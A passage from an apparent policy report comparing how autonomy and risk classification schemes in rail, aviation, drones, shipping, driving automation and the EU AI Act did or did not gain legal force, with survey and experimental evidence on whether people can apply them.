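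Level 3 relied on the control centre knowing where every train was and whether each was complete. The ERTMS Users Group's *ERTMS/ETCS Hybrid Train Detection* (2026), written for the railways that use the system, explains why this fails in practice. The control centre can't locate a train that has lost its radio link or had its equipment switched off, and staff may still move that train. If the control system fails and restarts, it has no position for any train, and staff may need a long time to check the whole area.

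Proving that a train was complete was also difficult. IRSE News' *ERTMS L3 The gamechanger* (2017) reported that this already seemed possible for passenger trains, but that nobody had a reliable method for freight trains, whose wagons change from trip to trip. The trade magazine Rail Engineer added that none of the proposed solutions had proved acceptable in operation and that safety approval would be hard to get.

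Engineers settled on a compromise that keeps a few detectors, typically around points, and divides the long stretches between them into virtual blocks that exist only in software. Trains that can confirm they are complete follow each other closely through these blocks, and other trains keep a longer distance. If the blocks are short enough, the line can carry as many trains as under pure level 3.

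This hybrid doesn't fit the old boundary, because one train runs as level 3 and the next as level 2 on the same line. Both levels also used the same radio link, so a train builder could learn little from the distinction beyond whether the train had to report its own completeness. The merged rules make that report optional unless the line requires it, so the duty now depends on a function rather than on the level number.

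Technical documents quickly adopted the change. In late 2022 the ERTMS Users Group renamed the hybrid concept to match the new rules, and its *Hybrid Train Detection engineering* (2024) removed the term "Level 3" so that the guideline would work under either version of the rules. A German specification from Digitale Schiene Deutschland describes such trains as running at level 2, with "previously Level 3" in brackets. Few railways had anything to lose from the change because hardly any line in regular service had depended on level 3.

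According to Europe's Rail's *Decision of the System Pillar Steering Group* (2026), railways were installing "Level 2 Moving Block" and hybrid detection on dedicated lines by June 2026 to increase capacity. Freight trains will have to report their length and completeness to run on those lines.

### The American list of accidents

On 12 September 2008 a commuter train passed a red signal at Chatsworth in Los Angeles and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. Five weeks later the Rail Safety Improvement Act required "positive train control" on much of the American network. Congress defined the technology by what it had to prevent, which U.S. Code (2008) lists as collisions between trains, derailments caused by excessive speed, trains entering work zones, and trains running through switches left in the wrong position.

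The mandate covers main lines that carry passengers or heavy freight traffic that includes the most toxic gases. It names no grade, level or product. A train with positive train control and a driver is roughly at GoA 1, but a law requiring "GoA 1" would not have required railroads to protect track workers or check switches. A law requiring an ETCS level would have fixed how information travels between track and train, which Congress had no reason to specify. Freight railroads mostly chose a system that uses satellite positioning and radio, while Amtrak's line between Washington and Boston uses transponders.

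This approach took longer than Congress had planned. The first deadline was the end of 2015. That October, with many railroads far from ready, Congress moved it to the end of 2018 and allowed extensions to the end of 2020. The amended statute, reproduced in U.S. Code's *Implementation of positive train control systems* (2018), gave railroads 90 days to file new plans. On 29 December 2020, two days before the final deadline, the Federal Railroad Administration announced in *Positive Train Control (PTC)* that the technology was running on all 57,536 required route miles. The agency had certified each railroad's system, and the railroads reported that trains could operate across one another's lines.

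A list of accidents also shows what a mandate leaves out. The Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)* (2018) noted that the technology would not prevent trespasser or road-crossing deaths, which make up the vast majority of rail deaths. Other countries have not copied the American definition. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Positive train control system* (2026) describes it as specific to the United States and its operating and regulatory conditions.

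### Few buyers and approval before service

Of the five explanations for why one scheme wins, an early start is the least able to explain the success of ETCS. The national systems came first and had all the users, yet European law is phasing them out. They have lasted for decades because replacing them means refitting both track and trains. Legal authority explains much more here than it did with the SAE levels, although the railways and manufacturers who wrote the specification also had excellent access to the rule-makers. Unlike ETCS, the grades of automation were in use long before they became law, because metro operators had already adopted them when the EU wrote them into legislation.

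Fit to the legal question explains all three cases well. The EU uses ETCS levels to decide what equipment a train needs, and grades of automation to mark how far its rules on automatic driving extend. Congress wanted to prevent certain accidents and listed them. Easy verification explains the cases less well. An inspector can see whether a line has radio, but the American regulator had to examine every railroad's system.

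Rail also has few buyers, and nothing runs until an authority has approved it. Theories of standards mostly leave out both features. A national railway that orders signalling for a whole corridor can write "ETCS level 2" into the contract, and every bidder has to learn what it means. An assessor then checks the equipment before it carries passengers, so disagreements over the class are found early. Carmakers sell to millions of people and classify their own products. Contracts probably did as much as legislation to spread the rail terms, though showing this would take a survey of tender documents.

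The United States also had few buyers and early approval. Seven large freight railroads owned most of the track, the mandate covered only about 40 railroads, and the regulator had to certify each system. The railroads ended up with compatible equipment but no classification. These two conditions can therefore produce a shared technology, but they don't by themselves put a classification into law. European legislators needed one because they let each railway choose among several kinds of trackside equipment, and a train builder has to know which kind a line has.

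## Aviation and shipping: many autonomy scales, few in law

Metro operators already shared one grading scale when EU law adopted it. Aviation and shipping had many autonomy scales, some decades older than J3016, but their regulators have mostly based legal duties on other facts, such as how far a pilot can see or how much harm a fault could do.

### A ladder for undersea robots

Most of these scales descend from a ten-level scale for remotely steered underwater vehicles, which Sheridan and Verplank (1978) drew up in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. The levels are given here in the wording that later researchers made familiar.

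| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and decides whether to inform the person |
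| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person |

The steps measure different things. From level 2 to level 4, the computer offers fewer and fewer options. Levels 5 and 6 differ in whether silence counts as consent, and levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person is told afterwards.

A single number also can't show that a machine does one part of a job alone and leaves another part to a person. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore split the work into four stages, each with its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. An undersea vehicle might scan the seabed and mark likely objects by itself, wait for the operator to choose one, and then close its gripper automatically. Its level of automation would be low for choosing an action and high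 for the other three stages.

Parasuraman and his co-authors wanted to help designers decide what to automate and how far. They advised judging each choice first by its effect on the people involved, including their workload and skills, and then by the machine's reliability and the consequences of its mistakes. They favoured less automation for decisions with serious consequences than for gathering information. A profile that rates each stage separately describes a system better than a single ladder does, but it works much worse as a legal category. With ten levels for each of the four stages, there would be 10,000 profiles, and a legislator would have to decide which needed a permit.

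The 1978 scale never acquired legal force, but researchers still treat it as a forerunner of newer scales. For instance, Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026) trace levels for AI agents back to it in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*.

### The Pentagon's levels

The US armed forces adopted autonomy scales for drones and unmanned vehicles. In the early 2000s the Air Force's research laboratory ranked aircraft from 0 (remotely piloted) to 10 (fully autonomous), with teamwork between several aircraft about halfway up. A working group led by NIST, the federal standards agency, scored systems on mission difficulty, environmental difficulty and independence from people. The Pentagon's 2011 roadmap for unmanned systems used only four levels, from human-operated to fully autonomous. A drone could therefore have several official scores, with no way to convert one into another.

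In July 2012 the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the Secretary of Defense, told the Pentagon to stop relying on levels of autonomy. According to its report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the department had paid for many studies of these levels, which were "not particularly helpful" to designers. The board thought the levels did harm by drawing attention to the computer and away from how the computer and its operator work together. Designers who treated the levels as a development plan had added individual functions without making the whole system more resilient.

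The board also argued that one level can't describe a whole vehicle, because an operator may control some functions directly while delegating others, and the mix changes during a mission. A drone might fly between waypoints unaided while a person watches its camera feed and decides what to look at next.

The board proposed replacing levels with a three-part analysis. Designers would work out which tasks belong to the computer and which to each person, from the vehicle operator up to the mission commander. They would ask how this division changes between launch, mission and recovery. They would also state the trade-offs openly, such as when software tuned for expected situations becomes brittle in unexpected ones.

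The Defense Science Board advised against using levels even though it wanted more autonomy and complained that the services neglected proven functions such as automatic take-off and landing. It based its case on a reading of the studies and on what its members saw in practice, not on an experiment. The board was concerned with design and did not consider whether levels might work as a trigger for approval, though the mixed and changing levels it described would cause trouble there too.

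Four months later the department issued Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems, which it revised in 2023. The directive sorts weapons into categories without ranking them on a scale. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further intervention. If an operator can watch it and stop an attack, it is also "operator-supervised". A semi-autonomous weapon, such as a homing missile, attacks only targets that an operator has selected.

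These categories create duties inside the department. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, and so are supervised systems that defend a crewed ship or base against attacks too fast for people to handle. A ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles while the crew can switch it off therefore needs no such review, but a drone that picks its own human targets does, though the directive does not ban it. C4ISRNET's *DoD releases autonomy study* (2016) describes a later study by the board, which also found that the department may develop such weapons but has to review them far more rigorously.

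The directive avoids the board's objection by classifying only one function, the selection and engagement of targets, and ignoring how the weapon navigates or lands. We can't credit the report for this, because the directive followed so soon that the department was probably already drafting it. The general vocabulary remained unsettled too. A research centre that advises the US military was still trying to define "autonomy" (CNA, 2017).

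### Landing in fog

Civil aviation has classes that pilots and manufacturers can't ignore. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, sorts landing approaches by decision height and runway visual range. Decision height is the height at which pilots must climb away unless they can see enough of the runway to land. Runway visual range is how far a pilot can see along the runway.

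In a Category I approach, the decision height is at least 200 feet and the visual range at least 550 metres. Category II goes down to 100 feet and 300 metres. Category III covers anything lower, including landings with no decision height at all. ICAO used to divide Category III into A, B and C but has merged them, much as the EU merged the top two ETCS levels.

ICAO's standards bind states, so the categories bind airlines and crews through national and EU law. In the United States, federal regulations forbid a Category II or III approach unless the crew has the right authorisations and the aircraft has the right instruments. In the EU, Regulation 965/2012 requires an airline to obtain a specific approval for landings in such low visibility. Any qualified instrument pilot may fly a Category I approach, but a crew that continues below the Category I limits without approval breaks the law.

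The definition of a Category III landing doesn't include automation. Most of these landings are automatic, but some airlines' pilots fly them by hand with a head-up display, which projects guidance onto a screen between the pilot and the windscreen. Instruments beside the runway measure the visual range, so the pilots, the airline and the regulator all have the same number.

### Software levels A to E

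Regulators sort aircraft software by what would happen if it failed. The scheme comes from DO-178C, a 2011 standard by RTCA, a private American body, and its European counterpart EUROCAE. An earlier edition introduced the five levels, A to E, in 1992.

| Level | Worst effect of a fault | Objectives | Needing independent checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: normally the loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
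| B | Hazardous: a few deaths or serious injuries, or a crew close to overwhelmed | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major: a much heavier workload for the crew, or injuries | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor: slightly more work, or inconvenience | 26 | 2 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

An objective is something the developer must show, such as that the tests cover every requirement. The levels set how rigorous the work must be because nobody can credibly measure a software failure rate as low as one in a billion hours.

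In an automatic landing, for example, software raises the airliner's nose just before touchdown, a manoeuvre called the flare. If the software gave the wrong command at 30 feet in fog, the pilots would have a couple of seconds to react and might not see the runway, so the aircraft could crash. Engineers classify that effect as catastrophic, which puts the software at level A.

The level then determines how thoroughly the developer must test. Suppose the flare starts if the landing mode is on and at least one of two radio altimeters gives a valid height. At level C the tests must run every instruction in the program, and test 1 below is enough for the instruction that starts the flare. At level B the tests must also make each decision both true and false, which takes tests 1 and 2. At level A the tests must show that each input can change the result by itself.

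| Test | Landing mode on | Altimeter 1 valid | Altimeter 2 valid | Flare starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the landing mode, tests 1 and 3 only in the first altimeter, and tests 3 and 4 only in the second. Four of the eight possible combinations are therefore enough to meet the level A criterion. With ten inputs, the minimum would normally be eleven tests out of 1,024.

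If the same company sold a version that only displays a flare cue, for pilots flying by hand in clear weather, the pilots could probably correct a wrong cue. The fault might then count as major, and the software would drop to level C. Autonomy affects the result because an error is less serious when a person can catch it, but nobody has to give the software an autonomy level.

DO-178C is legally optional. The binding rule is in the airworthiness regulations, which in the United States require that catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems be extremely improbable. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts DO-178C in an advisory circular as one way to satisfy the software part of that rule, and European regulators do the same. A developer may propose another method but must persuade the regulator that it is as good, so nearly everyone follows the standard. By contrast, NHTSA's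 2016 guidance for carmakers had no binding rule behind it.

As with the SAE levels, the manufacturer assigns the class, but the regulator can examine the reasoning before the aircraft flies passengers. That check can fail, as it did with the 737 MAX. Boeing classed an unwanted activation of its new MCAS flight-control software in normal flight as "major", assuming that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. Two crews could not, and the crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Failure classes depend on a guess about human behaviour, a weakness that Koopman also found in level 2 driving. In aviation, the manufacturer has to write the guess down and defend it, so investigators can at least test it.

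### Drones by risk

The EU's drone categories are based on the flight. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) developed them, and the Commission made them binding in Regulation 2019/947.

A small drone that photographs a roof while its pilot watches it is in the "open" category. The drone must weigh less than 25 kg and normally stay within 120 metres of the ground, and the pilot needs no permission for the flight. If the operator sends the same drone out of sight along 20 km of power line, the flight is in the "specific" category, and the operator usually needs an authorisation from the national aviation authority, based on a risk assessment. The standard method assesses the danger to people on the ground and to other aircraft, then assigns one of six levels that set how much evidence the operator must provide. Carrying passengers puts a drone in the "certified" category, where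 the law treats it much like an ordinary aircraft and requires certificates for the machine and the operator.

A drone's software can stay the same while its operator's legal duties change. Autonomy matters at one point, because the open category requires the remote pilot to be able to keep control. The regulation defines an autonomous operation as one in which the pilot can't intervene, so a drone that nobody can override has to fly in the specific category or a stricter one.

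American law first regulated drones by whether the pilot could see them. Under the FAA's Part 107 rules of 2016, most commercial operators need an individual waiver to fly beyond visual line of sight, as CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains. The proposed Part 108 would replace these waivers with a general system. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations*, flights would stay at or below 400 feet and start from controlled sites whose boundaries the FAA has approved. Operators would need either a permit or a stricter certificate, depending on factors such as fleet size, drone weight and how many people live below.

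The most disputed duty would require crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position to give way to drones in some circumstances, although not near airports or above the most crowded areas. The duty would depend on the crewed aircraft's radio equipment, regardless of how autonomous the drone is.

Congress told the FAA to propose the Part 108 rule by September 2024, but the agency did not do so until August 2025. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the final version entered White House review on 10 July 2026 and was still there on 3 December, four days before the statutory deadline. The FAA had reopened the comment period in January for more input on the right-of-way terms, and the Government Accountability Office later found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance.

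### EASA's levels for AI

Aviation may yet get an autonomy scale with legal consequences. EASA sorts AI systems into three levels by their relationship with the person using them. At level 1 the AI assists a human. At level 2 the human and the AI work as a team, and the AI may make some decisions under the human's supervision. Level 3 is advanced automation, and in its upper half the human cannot override the machine.

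EASA set out these levels in a 2020 roadmap and has written detailed guidance only for levels 1 and 2. There, the AI level helps determine which objectives apply, such as how the system must explain itself to a pilot or controller. How strictly the developer must meet them also depends on how bad a failure would be. A level 1 assistant whose failure would be dangerous could therefore require more work than a level 2 assistant whose failure would be harmless. EASA has kept the older logic of levels A to E and added its new scale to it.

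In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on its first formal proposal for AI and planned a second proposal on applying the material in each area of aviation. Its levels had no legal force at that point. Even the final specifications would work mainly as DO-178C does, as an accepted way of meeting existing rules.

### Four degrees for ships

Shipping started with an official autonomy scale. In 2018 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, adopted four degrees of autonomy for a scoping exercise on which of its treaties would obstruct ships with few or no crew. Haynes Boone's *Slow Steaming to a Mandatory International MASS Code* lists them: a crewed ship with automated processes and decision support, a remotely controlled ship with seafarers on board, a remotely controlled ship without them, and a fully autonomous ship.

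Lawyers and officials used the degrees to check whether each treaty's rules would fit ships at each degree. For example, a rule that requires a lookout on the bridge might suit a degree-one ship but obstruct a degree-three ship. IMO (2018) called the order non-hierarchical, although the numbers look like a ranking, and noted that a ship could operate at more than one degree in a single voyage.

Classification societies wrote their own scales around the same time. These societies are private bodies that set technical rules for ships and inspect them, often on behalf of governments, and insurers generally expect a ship to have their approval. Lloyd's Register, Bureau Veritas and DNV each published guidance on autonomous ships between 2016 and 2019.

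| Scale | Classes | What it sorts |
|---|---|---|
| IMO | 4 degrees | The ship, by remote or autonomous control and by whether seafarers are on board |
| Lloyd's Register | 7 levels, AL 0 to AL 6 | How closely people supervise the ship's decisions |
| Bureau Veritas | 5 degrees, A0 to A4 | Who takes decisions, with separate scores for control from on board and from shore |
| DNV | 5 classes, from manual to autonomous | Navigation functions, one at a time |

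The IMO and Lloyd's Register scales can rate the same ship differently. If a captain steers a ship from an office ashore and nobody is on board, the ship is at IMO's degree three. Its Lloyd's Register level could still be quite low, because a person takes every decision. Both ratings are correct, since the IMO degree depends on where the people are and the Lloyd's Register level depends on what they do.

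IMO first intended to keep its degrees. When its scoping exercise ended in 2021, its safety committee favoured a new code "suitable for all four degrees of autonomy", as Baird Maritime's *IMO Maritime Safety Committee completes regulatory scoping exercise covering autonomous ships* reported. The committee soon asked a working group to consider amending the degrees if it had time, and in June 2023 it agreed on different working terms, including "modes of operation", according to IACS (2026), a paper from the classification societies' association.

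### What the 2026 code uses instead

IMO adopted its code for autonomous ships in May 2026, and the text is in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026). The code does not use the four degrees of autonomy in its definitions, approval process or certificates. It defines an autonomous ship as one that can operate without human interaction "to a varying degree".

A mode of operation specifies whether a ship's functions run autonomously or by remote control, and whether people are on board. IMO's old degrees drew the same two distinctions, but IMO now applies them to each function and each part of the voyage. No single degree fits a container ship if software steers it in mid-ocean, a team on shore monitors its engines, and its crew takes the wheel near port. Under the code, the ship's certificate comes with a record that lists every function in each phase of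 the voyage, who or what performs it, who supervises, and where they are.

The owner must also assess the risks and describe the ship's operating limits and the safe state it enters if it exceeds them. The national authority approves the design in stages, inspectors survey the ship every year, and any control centre on shore needs its own certificate. If a centre approved for one ship takes on a second, the authority may have to review the approval. Under the code, a human master remains responsible in every mode and must have the means to intervene.

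None of this binds shipowners internationally yet. According to IMO's announcement, *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew*, the code is non-mandatory, covers cargo ships and took effect on 1 July 2026. A government can make it binding on ships under its own flag. IMO plans to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030, which would take effect in January 2032, according to Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026).

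The old vocabulary is still in use, though no longer officially. After the code's adoption, the trade site gCaptain still wrote that it covers four degrees of autonomy. Shahbakhsh (2026) objects to this habit in *Stop talking about degrees of autonomy*, a commentary for the industry group Shipping Australia. She credits the degrees with starting a difficult conversation, but argues that a port or a pilot needs to know who has control during an approach and what happens if the radio link fails, and a degree doesn't specify either.

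### Why the autonomy scales split

In the earlier model of two competing schemes, users converge only if the gain from sharing a vocabulary outweighs the difference in how well the schemes fit their needs. A naval laboratory and an Air Force programme office gained little by matching each other's numbers, because no permit or certificate used them. Each could easily invent a scale for its own problem. An aircraft maker that invented its own software levels, by contrast, would have to defend them to every regulator whose approval it needed.

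Neither an early start nor official backing explains which classifications gained legal force in aviation and shipping. Sheridan and Verplank's ladder is widely known among researchers and predates DO-178C's lettered software levels by 14 years and the EU's drone categories by four decades, but it never became binding. The IMO wrote the degrees of autonomy itself, and they were widely used, but it still dropped them from its code.

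A better explanation is how well a scale fits the legal question. Before an aircraft or a ship enters service, an authority wants to know what could go wrong and under what conditions. Its level of autonomy is only indirect evidence of this, since a manual control that jams may be dangerous while an autonomous coffee machine on board is harmless. In traffic law, the main question is whether somebody must watch the road, which can be read directly from an autonomy class.

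The binding classes also apply to things that can have only one class at a time. A landing approach has one visual range, a piece of software has one worst failure, and a drone flight either goes beyond the pilot's sight or doesn't. A warship or container ship does dozens of things at once, and the division of work between crew and machines differs for each. Where law does use autonomy, it narrows the question in the same way. Directive 3000.09 defines autonomy by the choice of targets, and the EU's drone rules define it by whether the pilot can intervene.

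Ease of verification is a weaker explanation. It fits the landing categories, which depend on a measurement, but not software levels, which take months of expert analysis. Regulators accept that work because there are few manufacturers and each design needs approval only once before thousands of flights. Rail has the same advantage, and its grades of automation did enter EU law. A metro line usually runs at one grade all day, with the same few tasks divided the same way at every station, so the grade describes it well enough for a rule.

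## Surveys and experiments on whether people can apply the scales

Instruments can measure the visual range on a runway, but a person has to assign an SAE level or an EU risk class by reading a definition and deciding whether a system fits it. Careful readers may disagree. Researchers have tested drivers on the SAE levels, and firms and experts on the EU's AI classes. They have rarely given several people the same system and counted how many choose the same class, which would be the most direct test.

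### What drivers make of the levels

Seppelt, Reimer and colleagues, in *Consumer Confusion with Levels of Vehicle Automation*, surveyed 292 drivers online in July 2018. Of these, 111 read SAE's names and definitions for the six levels, and 181 read simpler ones that the researchers had written. For each level, respondents ticked which of four tasks they would still do themselves: braking and accelerating, steering, watching the surroundings, and responding in an emergency. With the definitions in front of them, they averaged 2.77 correct answers out of four, compared with the two expected from random guessing.

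| SAE name | Researchers' name | Score for the researchers' name | Compared with SAE's |
|---|---|---|---|
| No driving automation (0) | Intervention technology | 3.05 | Worse |
| Driver assistance (1) | Assisted driving | 3.52 | Better |
| Partial (2) | Supervised driving | About 2.6 | No clear difference |
| Conditional (3) | Self-driving test vehicle | About 2.5 | Better |
| High (4) | Conditional self-driving | 1.62 | Worse |
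| Full (5) | Driverless | 3.06 | No clear difference |

Simpler wording did not solve the problem. People understood the ends of the scale best, and they scored below chance on "conditional self-driving". Its definition said that the technology does all the driving in limited conditions, so some respondents may have ticked what they would do outside those conditions. The comparison is also uneven, because a test vehicle with a professional supervisor is not equivalent to SAE's level 3. The sample came from university websites and had an average age above 60. Seppelt and colleagues suggested telling people only whether they are "driving" or "riding".

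Drivers did somewhat better in a real car. Novakazi, Johansson and colleagues (*Levels of What?*, 2021) took 20 people on 90-minute drives around San Francisco Bay. The car seemed to drive itself, but a researcher was driving it from hidden controls in the back seat. Participants could use a level 2 mode at any time and a level 4 mode only in congested traffic. The researchers told them beforehand that they were responsible in level 2 and could relax in level 4.

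All of them understood that level 2 needed constant attention and that level 4 did not. They were less sure who was in control at level 2, and several described it as sharing control with the car. Some wrongly believed that the level 2 mode needed other vehicles around it, when only the level 4 mode did, and some wrongly believed that the level 4 mode could read traffic lights. The study covered only twenty people who had just heard the rules, so it doesn't show how often ordinary owners get them wrong. Still, the drivers understood whether they had to watch the road, which most traffic laws depend on, and made mistakes about the operating conditions, which the level number doesn't specify.

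Product names can mislead people even when the level is the same. Teoh's *What's in a name?* (2020) reported a telephone survey of 2,005 drivers, a nationally representative American sample. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety asked each driver about two of five names for level 2 systems and which behaviours they thought were safe while the system was on. People were most likely to call each behaviour safe when the name was "Autopilot". Almost half of those asked about that name thought they could safely take their hands off the wheel, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla's Autopilot Found Most Likely to Confuse Drivers on Safety* (2019). Because respondents were judging brand names, the survey supports marketing rules like California's more than it counts against the levels.

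Experience doesn't reliably correct a wrong first impression. In the AAA Foundation study *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, researchers briefly trained 90 drivers on a real level 2 system under an invented name. Many of the differences in what the drivers understood before driving the car persisted afterward, and some grew.

This confusion also weakens other research. *Global drivers and barriers to the public acceptance of autonomous vehicles* (2026), a survey in 17 countries, warns that some respondents may not have known how level 3 differs from driver assistance. Their answers may therefore show how they feel about new technology in general.

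### When level 3 hands back control

Experimenters have measured, mostly in simulators, how long drivers take to resume control when a level 3 car asks them to. In 2013 Christian Gold and colleagues in Munich gave drivers either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. Those with less time decided faster but generally drove worse. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) removed the time pressure and let 26 drivers take over a car travelling at 70 mph when they felt ready. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and in the longest case the car would have covered about 800 metres at that speed.

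A 2019 review by Bo Zhang and colleagues of 129 studies of drivers taking over from automated cars found that people took over faster when the situation was urgent, when they had practised, and when they had no phone or tablet in their hands. Drivers in a simulator know they are in an experiment and can't be hurt, so their times may not match those of a tired owner on a motorway. The spread of takeover times matters more for the law than the average, because level 3 assumes every driver will respond in time.

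Inagaki (2018) presented a critique of that assumption, developed with Thomas Sheridan, co-author of the ten-level ladder for undersea robots. They asked what a level 3 car should do if the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over. Suppose she takes over with probability p, and that outcome has value a. If the car brings itself to safety instead, the outcome has value b. If the car switches itself off and nobody is driving, the loss is c. In one design she can also refuse the request, which she does with probability v. The last column uses the invented values p = 0.9, v = 0.04, a = 1, b = 0.5 and c = 100.

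| What the car does after asking | Expected value | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Waits a fixed time, then switches off | pa − (1 − p)c | −9.1 |
| The same, but stops safely if the driver refuses | pa + vb − (1 − p − v)c | −5.08 |
| Keeps control until she takes over, and otherwise stops safely | pa + (1 − p)b | 0.95 |

The third design beats the first by (1 − p)(b + c), so it is better whenever some drivers fail to respond, whatever the exact numbers. A fourth design, in which the car switches off almost at once, is the worst because fewer drivers can react.

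Inagaki and Sheridan read the 2016 edition of J3016 as describing the first design. They argued that the best design fits neither level 3, because the car acts as its own fallback, nor level 4, because the car still expects the driver to respond. The 2014 edition included it under "high automation". They therefore thought the 2016 list lacked a level, and proposed either restoring the older class or redefining level 3. Inagaki also suggested that "modes" would have been a better word than "levels", since a higher number doesn't mean a better system.

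The blog Safe Autonomy (2021) argues that there is no gap between levels 3 and 4. A level 3 system that reaches a safe stop whatever goes wrong is by definition capable of level 4, and a level 4 car can still need a driver to resume driving after it has pulled over. That seems the better reading of the definitions, but it does not solve the safety problem, because two cars can both be at level 3 even if one stops safely when its driver faints and the other gives up control.

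The 2021 edition of SAE's driving automation taxonomy added the term "failure mitigation strategy" for what a car might do if the driver ignores a request to take over. CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* explains that this could mean the car stopping in its lane with hazard lights on. The taxonomy doesn't require anyone to build such a feature, but UN Regulation 157 requires a lane-keeping system to stop the car if the driver ignores its request.

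### Whom the levels serve

Some critics object to the levels even when people read them correctly. Two social scientists who worked with and interviewed developers of self-driving cars over three years argue that the levels benefit the developers far more than the public. The numbering makes progress towards a car that can go anywhere look steady, and it leaves out most of what a city would want to know, such as which streets, speeds and weather a system can handle. Waymo's minivans in Arizona and slow shuttles on their own track at Heathrow airport were both level 4 but had little else in common. The researchers would rather have companies describe the conditions in which their vehicles work.

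They also wrote that a test car can't be above level 3 if it needs a backup driver to be safe, although under J3016 the level depends on what the maker intends. Informed readers can give the same car different levels, but one example doesn't show how often this happens.

Hopkins and Schwanen argue in *Talking about automated vehicles* (2021) that the SAE levels have "performative effects", meaning that a description can change what it describes. If engineers and investors treat level 5 as the goal, for example, they may put money into cars that can drive anywhere instead of buses that run well on one route. Hopkins and Schwanen think experts and technology dominate the debate, and they want more attention to places. Their argument is plausible but hard to test, because nobody can observe the same industry without the levels. Evidence that firms changed their plans after 2014 to match the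 levels would support it.

*Unsafe At Any Level*, by researchers who study automation in aviation and the military, cites nearly 70 years of research showing that people are bad at supervising machines for long periods. It concludes that crashes at level 2 are foreseeable. A court can hold a designer liable for a foreseeable accident that a precaution would have prevented, so on this view research on how drivers behave could affect a maker's liability even if no statute mentions a level.

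The SAE committee responds that it wrote J3016 for engineers and only the one-page chart for the general public. Since 2021 it has called levels 1 and 2 "driver support" in the document. It avoids the words "autonomous" and "self-driving" because people use them for too many different things, and it says the numbers name kinds of system and do not rank them by merit. This is a fair answer to anyone who blames the committee for careless advertising, but it is weaker where legislators have copied the definitions, because people such as police officers, jurors and owners then have to read them. Legislators may be confused too. Auto Innovators (2022), the American carmakers' association, wrote to SAE about "persistent confusion among consumers and policymakers" over the difference between level 2 and levels 3 to 5. The association had an interest in the matter because it wanted a federal law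 on automated driving, but it had little reason to invent the confusion.

### Firms and the EU's risk classes

The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few uses, regulates "high-risk" ones heavily, requires some others to tell people that they are dealing with AI, and leaves the rest mostly alone. In its study *AI Act* (2023), appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes AI in business, applied the draft law to 106 systems for tasks such as hiring, purchasing and marketing. It judged 19 to be high-risk, 44 low-risk and one possibly prohibited, and couldn't decide about the other 42. The high-risk share was therefore between 18 and 58 per cent, while the European Commission had expected 5 to 15 per cent.

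The doubts were concentrated in certain areas. Nine of the ten human resources systems were clearly high-risk, but seven of the ten for accounting and finance were unclear. For example, banks have to screen payments for money laundering, and appliedAI couldn't tell whether software that does this works "on behalf of" the police. The team gave one answer for each system, so the exercise measured the team's own uncertainty and didn't test whether different people would agree.

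A much larger successor, appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, didn't settle that question. It covers 628 German AI start-ups under the final Act. Five AI models voted on the class of each product, and two people checked the results. They could not classify 69 firms. Of the other 559, 25.4 per cent had at least one high-risk product. The models' vote matched the final label for 89.6 per cent of firms, but it wrongly put 49 of the 270 low-risk firms in the high-risk class. The reviewers were checking labels that the models had already assigned, which tends to pull people towards agreement, and the institute doesn't report how often the two reviewers disagreed. Part of the difficulty was that the law focuses on use, so the same software for predicting breakdowns may be low-risk in a factory and high-risk on a wind turbine.

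In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) studied how firms classify their own systems. They built an online questionnaire that follows the Act's rules and tested it on 78 employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff. Eleven worked through it with researchers present, and half of those who later answered a follow-up question felt confident using it unaided. The other 67 worked alone, and 21 of them reported trouble with particular questions. The most common complaint was about a rule that depends on whether any of 20 other EU product laws requires an outside inspection. In the observed sessions, some people answered the question about banned uses by imagining how somebody might misuse the system, although the question was about its intended purpose.

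Schnitzer and colleagues had no answer key, so we know how sure people felt but not how often they were right. They mention an earlier study by Hanif and colleagues that tested the accuracy of people without legal training. It gave early evidence that they could do the task, though it used a draft of the Act.

*Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (2026) reports the closest thing to a direct test. It was very small, with five experts classifying two systems from their documents. All five put a hiring tool in the high-risk class. For a segmentation tool, three chose high-risk, which allows a product under heavy regulation, one chose prohibited, and one couldn't tell. Two of the experts said the documents did not support applying the rule on sorting people by biometric data, which had decided the tool's class. Better documents might have led the experts to agree.

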